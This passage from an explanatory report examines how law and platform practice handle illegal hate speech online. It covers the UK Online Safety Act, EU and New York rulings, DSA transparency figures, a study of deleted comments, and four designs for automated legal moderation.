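Section 192 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires less certainty from a platform than a criminal court needs to convict. The platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. It bases this judgement on the information reasonably available to it, such as the post, the complaint and the user's profile.

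The communications regulator, Ofcom, published guidance on these judgements in December 2024, and the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Ofcom explains that a finding under this test doesn't make the user guilty of a crime. A platform must remove illegal content swiftly once it becomes aware of it, and run systems that limit how long the most serious types stay online. These include the offences of stirring up hatred.

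A moderator reviewing Post A would first have to decide whether "refugees" means a racial, national or ethnic group in this context. If it does, the moderator would still need reason to infer that the user intended to stir up racial hatred or that the post was likely to do so. The sentence alone gives little evidence of either, but the user's other posts might give more. Broader public order offences covering abusive words could also apply.

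Ofcom lets platforms enforce their own terms instead of judging each post under the criminal law, provided that those terms are wide enough to cover the illegal content. This saves platforms from analysing intent, but encourages them to write rules that prohibit more than the law does.

### Automated search after a court ruling

A court that finds a post illegal can order the platform to search for copies of it. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. A Facebook user had called her a traitor and a corrupt oaf in a comment on an article about refugees, and the Austrian courts considered the comment unlawful.

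The EU court held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them. The order may also cover equivalent posts whose message is essentially unchanged, as long as the platform doesn't have to legally assess the differences itself. The court expected platforms to use automated search tools for this. It also held that EU law doesn't prevent such orders from applying worldwide, within the limits of international law.

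The ruling concerned defamatory abuse of one person, and it suits such cases better than general hate speech because a search tool can find the same insult next to the same name. If a German court declared Post A unlawful, software could easily find "Refugees are filth!!!", but a search for the same words would also find "He was fined for writing that refugees are filth", which reports the offence. A platform can't separate the two without judging the context, and the ruling does not let a court require that judgment.

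### New York's reporting duty

A US state can't require platforms to remove constitutionally protected hate speech, so New York imposed procedural duties instead. It passed its Hateful Conduct Law in 2022, after a gunman in Buffalo published a manifesto online and livestreamed part of a mass shooting. The law requires social networks to let users report hateful conduct and to publish a clear policy on how they will respond (*Volokh v James*, New York Court of Appeals, 2026).

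The legal blogger Eugene Volokh and the video platform Rumble challenged the New York law. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues in *Volokh v. James* that the law is vague and pressures platforms to act against protected speech. A federal district court blocked enforcement. The state appealed, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked New York's highest court what the law requires (*Volokh v. James*, 2025).

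That court answered on 23 June 2026 that networks need not adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct (Bloomberg Law, *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle*, 2026) or reply to users' reports (New York State Bar Association, 2026). Mann and Polster note in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (2026) that the court was divided, and they expect its interpretation to save the statute. The federal case continues.

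On this reading, a platform could accept a report about Post A, never reply and leave the post up. New York gains a reporting channel but does not control what counts as hate speech, so the platform still applies its own definition.

### What the EU's database records

Platforms must send their statements of reasons, without the posts themselves, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 active platforms for the 180 days to early September 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. These totals reveal little about hate speech. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* found that Google Shopping supplies most of the statements, nearly all of them about product listings.

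The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law. This is the most recent official figure for that split. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) provides newer figures for eight social networks. The table covers the second half of 2025 and includes every kind of violation. Its last two columns give the accuracy that the platforms reported for their automated systems.

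| Platform | Statements (millions) | Terms enforced on the platform's own initiative | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 | 99.90% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 53.17 | 99.84% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 169.25 | 99.96% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pinterest | 169.07 | 99.71% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| YouTube | 51.88 | 94.73%, almost all of it advertising | 0.86 (user content) | 0.0015 (user content) |
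| Snapchat | 2.45 | 28.20% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| X | 0.22 | None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LinkedIn | 0.18 | 82.38% | 0.98 | 0.87 |

On Facebook, notices of illegal content from ordinary users and organisations led to 186,213 of the 184 million statements, or about one in 1,000. A larger share of the removed posts may have been illegal, because a post can break both the law and a platform's rules. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that they file such posts under their rules. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked these overlaps, and it did so for 28.9% of its decisions under its terms. That figure covers all types of violations on Snapchat and can't be applied to hate speech on other platforms, but it shows that filing each decision under either the law or the platform's rules may leave a lot of illegal content uncounted.

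The database encourages this. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that anything a platform's terms specifically prohibit is also a violation of its terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either the specific category or the catch-all one. Even the most relevant category, "illegal or harmful speech", combines illegal speech with harmful speech, which a lawyer would want to separate.

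Some entries are hard to believe. X filed only statements about illegal content, nearly all of them labelled as synthetic media, yet it reported 20.87 million actions under its own rules in its transparency report. X also marked almost every decision as manual, although it supposedly made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram classified no decisions as fully automated, despite describing extensive automation in their reports. TikTok classified 91% of its decisions as fully automated.

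The accuracy figures have similar problems. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 but a recall of 0.52, meaning that its systems missed almost half of violations. Accuracy can still be that high because violations are rare. YouTube's recall would mean that it missed more than 99% of violations in user content. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in comparing platforms, and the figures don't isolate hate speech.

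### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

The Future of Free Speech tried to measure over-removal directly. It chose 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media outlets, politicians and parties, 20 from each of three countries. In June and July 2023, it monitored each country's pages and channels for two weeks, collecting new comments every eight to ten minutes to see which ones disappeared. Of the 1,276,731 comments collected, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared.

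Legal experts then judged whether deleted comments were legal, using random samples of 1,000 per platform in France and Germany and all deleted comments in Sweden. Native speakers sorted the legal comments by content. "Lawful hate speech" here means attacks based on a protected characteristic that broke no national law, and "opinion" means comments without linguistic attacks or spam.

| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Illegal, among deleted | Lawful hate speech, among deleted | Opinion, among deleted |
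|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 83.2% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 80.7% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 7.9% | 1.1% | About 57% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 12.5% | 3.0% | About 67% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 5.4% | 1.3% | About 57% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 5.4% | 18.7% | About 67% |

Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were therefore lawful. The think tank concludes that removing lawful content may be a bigger problem than failing to remove illegal content, and suggests that fear of NetzDG fines may explain the German results.

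The study can't distinguish between deletions by a comment's author, the page's administrator and the platform, and it treats all three as the same event. But a person who deletes their own comment to fix a typo hasn't been censored. The large share of harmless opinions among the deleted comments could mean that many people deleted their own, or that moderation was careless. Spam, whose removal few people would call a loss for public debate, made up 29.5% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages.

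The study can't establish whether deleting legal comments or leaving up illegal ones is the bigger problem, because the experts judged only deleted comments. At the sample's rate of 1.1%, about 250 of the 23,070 comments deleted from the German YouTube channels would be illegal. Another 178,279 comments stayed up. If just 0.2% of those were illegal, the channels would have left up more than 350 illegal comments, which is more than they removed.

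The evidence about NetzDG is also weak. The act applied to both platforms, yet German Facebook pages had a lower deletion rate than French ones. The samples came from a few large pages at slightly different times, and the French one overlapped with riots after police killed a teenager. When a deleted comment was a reply, the experts couldn't see the comment it replied to. The study does provide good evidence that most comments that disappear from such pages are lawful. This is unsurprising given the order of enforcement, because platforms and page owners never set out to remove only illegal speech.

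### The dispute over removal

Critics of European regulation argue that it affects speech outside Europe. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the committee's Republican majority, draws on thousands of subpoenaed company documents and claims that the European Commission pressured platforms into changing their global rules. If so, geoblocking would not contain the effect, because global rules also limit what Americans can post. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a reply to an earlier report in the series, points out that platforms left the flagged content up in all but one of the cases cited.

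Critics are right that platforms will be too cautious if the law punishes missed illegal posts more severely than wrongful removals. HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, accepts this even though it largely defends the DSA. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, criticises both NetzDG and the DSA. Users' appeals show that mistakes are common. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints since the DSA's appeal rules took effect. People probably appeal the most doubtful decisions, so the error rate for all removals should be lower. These appeals also cover far more than hate speech.

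There is less evidence about illegal posts that stay up. In a 2022 monitoring round under the old EU code, organisations reported posts that they considered illegal hate speech, and the platforms removed 63.6% of them. Some of the rest may have been lawful, because the organisations made the initial judgement and no court reviewed it. In May 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, said that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube routinely leave hate speech online (Page, 2026, *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*). But hate speech that breaks a platform's rules isn't necessarily illegal, and the disputes people bring to the centre aren't a random sample of posts.

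Over-removal and under-removal can happen on the same platform, as Posts C and A show. Raising the detector's threshold might spare Post C, and lowering it might catch Post A by accident, but no threshold would get both right for Germany, because the detector doesn't measure whether a post is illegal under German law. For hate speech law, which posts come down matters more than how many, though much of the public argument is about whether platforms remove too much or too little. The available figures provide very little information about which posts are removed.

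### Four ways to design the system

The table shows what would happen to Post A under four designs, assuming that the platform's global rule is Meta's, the models work correctly, and the post is illegal in Germany but lawful in Canada and the United States.

| Design | Germany | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| One global rule, with geoblocking after notices | Visible until a successful notice | Visible | Visible |
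| A local model for each country | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| One policy-reading model with a policy for each country | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

**Applying the strictest rule everywhere** is the simplest design to run, but hate speech laws don't form a scale from lenient to strict. Germany's list of protected groups is open-ended, while Canada's names characteristics such as age and gender identity. To satisfy both, a platform would have to combine their prohibitions, and each new country would add more, including Vietnam's limits on criticising the government. Wrongful removals would also increase with every law. If a platform ran separate checks for 20 laws and each wrongly flagged 0.5% of lawful posts, independently of the others, it would wrongly remove about 9.5% of them (1 − 0.995²⁰). In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the total would be lower.

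**Applying one global rule** is roughly what platforms do now. It gives users one rule to learn and leaves legal questions to people. But illegal posts that the rule allows stay up until someone finds the right form to report them. The choice of rule also matters a lot. YouTube's would remove Post A in all three countries, including the two where it is lawful.

**Local models.** A model trained on German legal judgements could hide Post A from German users without anyone having to complain first, and training on local posts can improve detection. But lawyers would have to label the data, and illegal posts are rare. At the rate found among abusive German tweets, collecting just 50 illegal examples for each of the 27 EU countries would mean reading about 150,000 posts. A separate model for each language wouldn't be enough, because German law also covers the English and Arabic posts that people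 in Germany read.

**One policy-reading model.** The platform writes a policy for each country, and the model applies the one for the country where the reader is. A post with readers in 27 countries may need 27 judgements, and the model must not confuse the policies. In the tests on § 130, models often flagged posts that were illegal under some other provision or merely offensive.

The biggest obstacle to running such a model on every post is that illegal posts are rare. In von Cossel's best test of a fixed legal tree, the model found 89% of the punishable posts and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the others. If 100 posts in a million were illegal under § 130, a model with those rates would find 89 of them and wrongly flag about 15,000 lawful ones. Ordinary posts are easier to judge than the abusive ones in that test, but even if the model wrongly flagged only a tenth as many, there would be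 about 17 wrongful flags for every correct one.

The same model would be far more useful for sorting complaints. If 13% of 1,000 complaints concerned illegal posts, about the share Facebook acted on under NetzDG, the model would correctly flag about 116 illegal posts and wrongly flag about 13 legal ones. Lawyers could then review the flagged posts first and check a sample of the rest. This would keep the current order of enforcement but speed up the legal step, so a German user's complaint about Post A would be less likely to stop at the check against Meta's rules. It would not help find illegal posts that nobody reports.

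A platform that fully automated the legal step would also have to choose which countries' laws to enforce. A prompt that hides criticism of the government in Vietnam is as easy to write as one that applies § 130 in Germany. Meta's slow review by lawyers and human rights staff leaves some illegal hate speech online for longer, but it let the company refuse to act against 77 of those Vietnamese pages and profiles.
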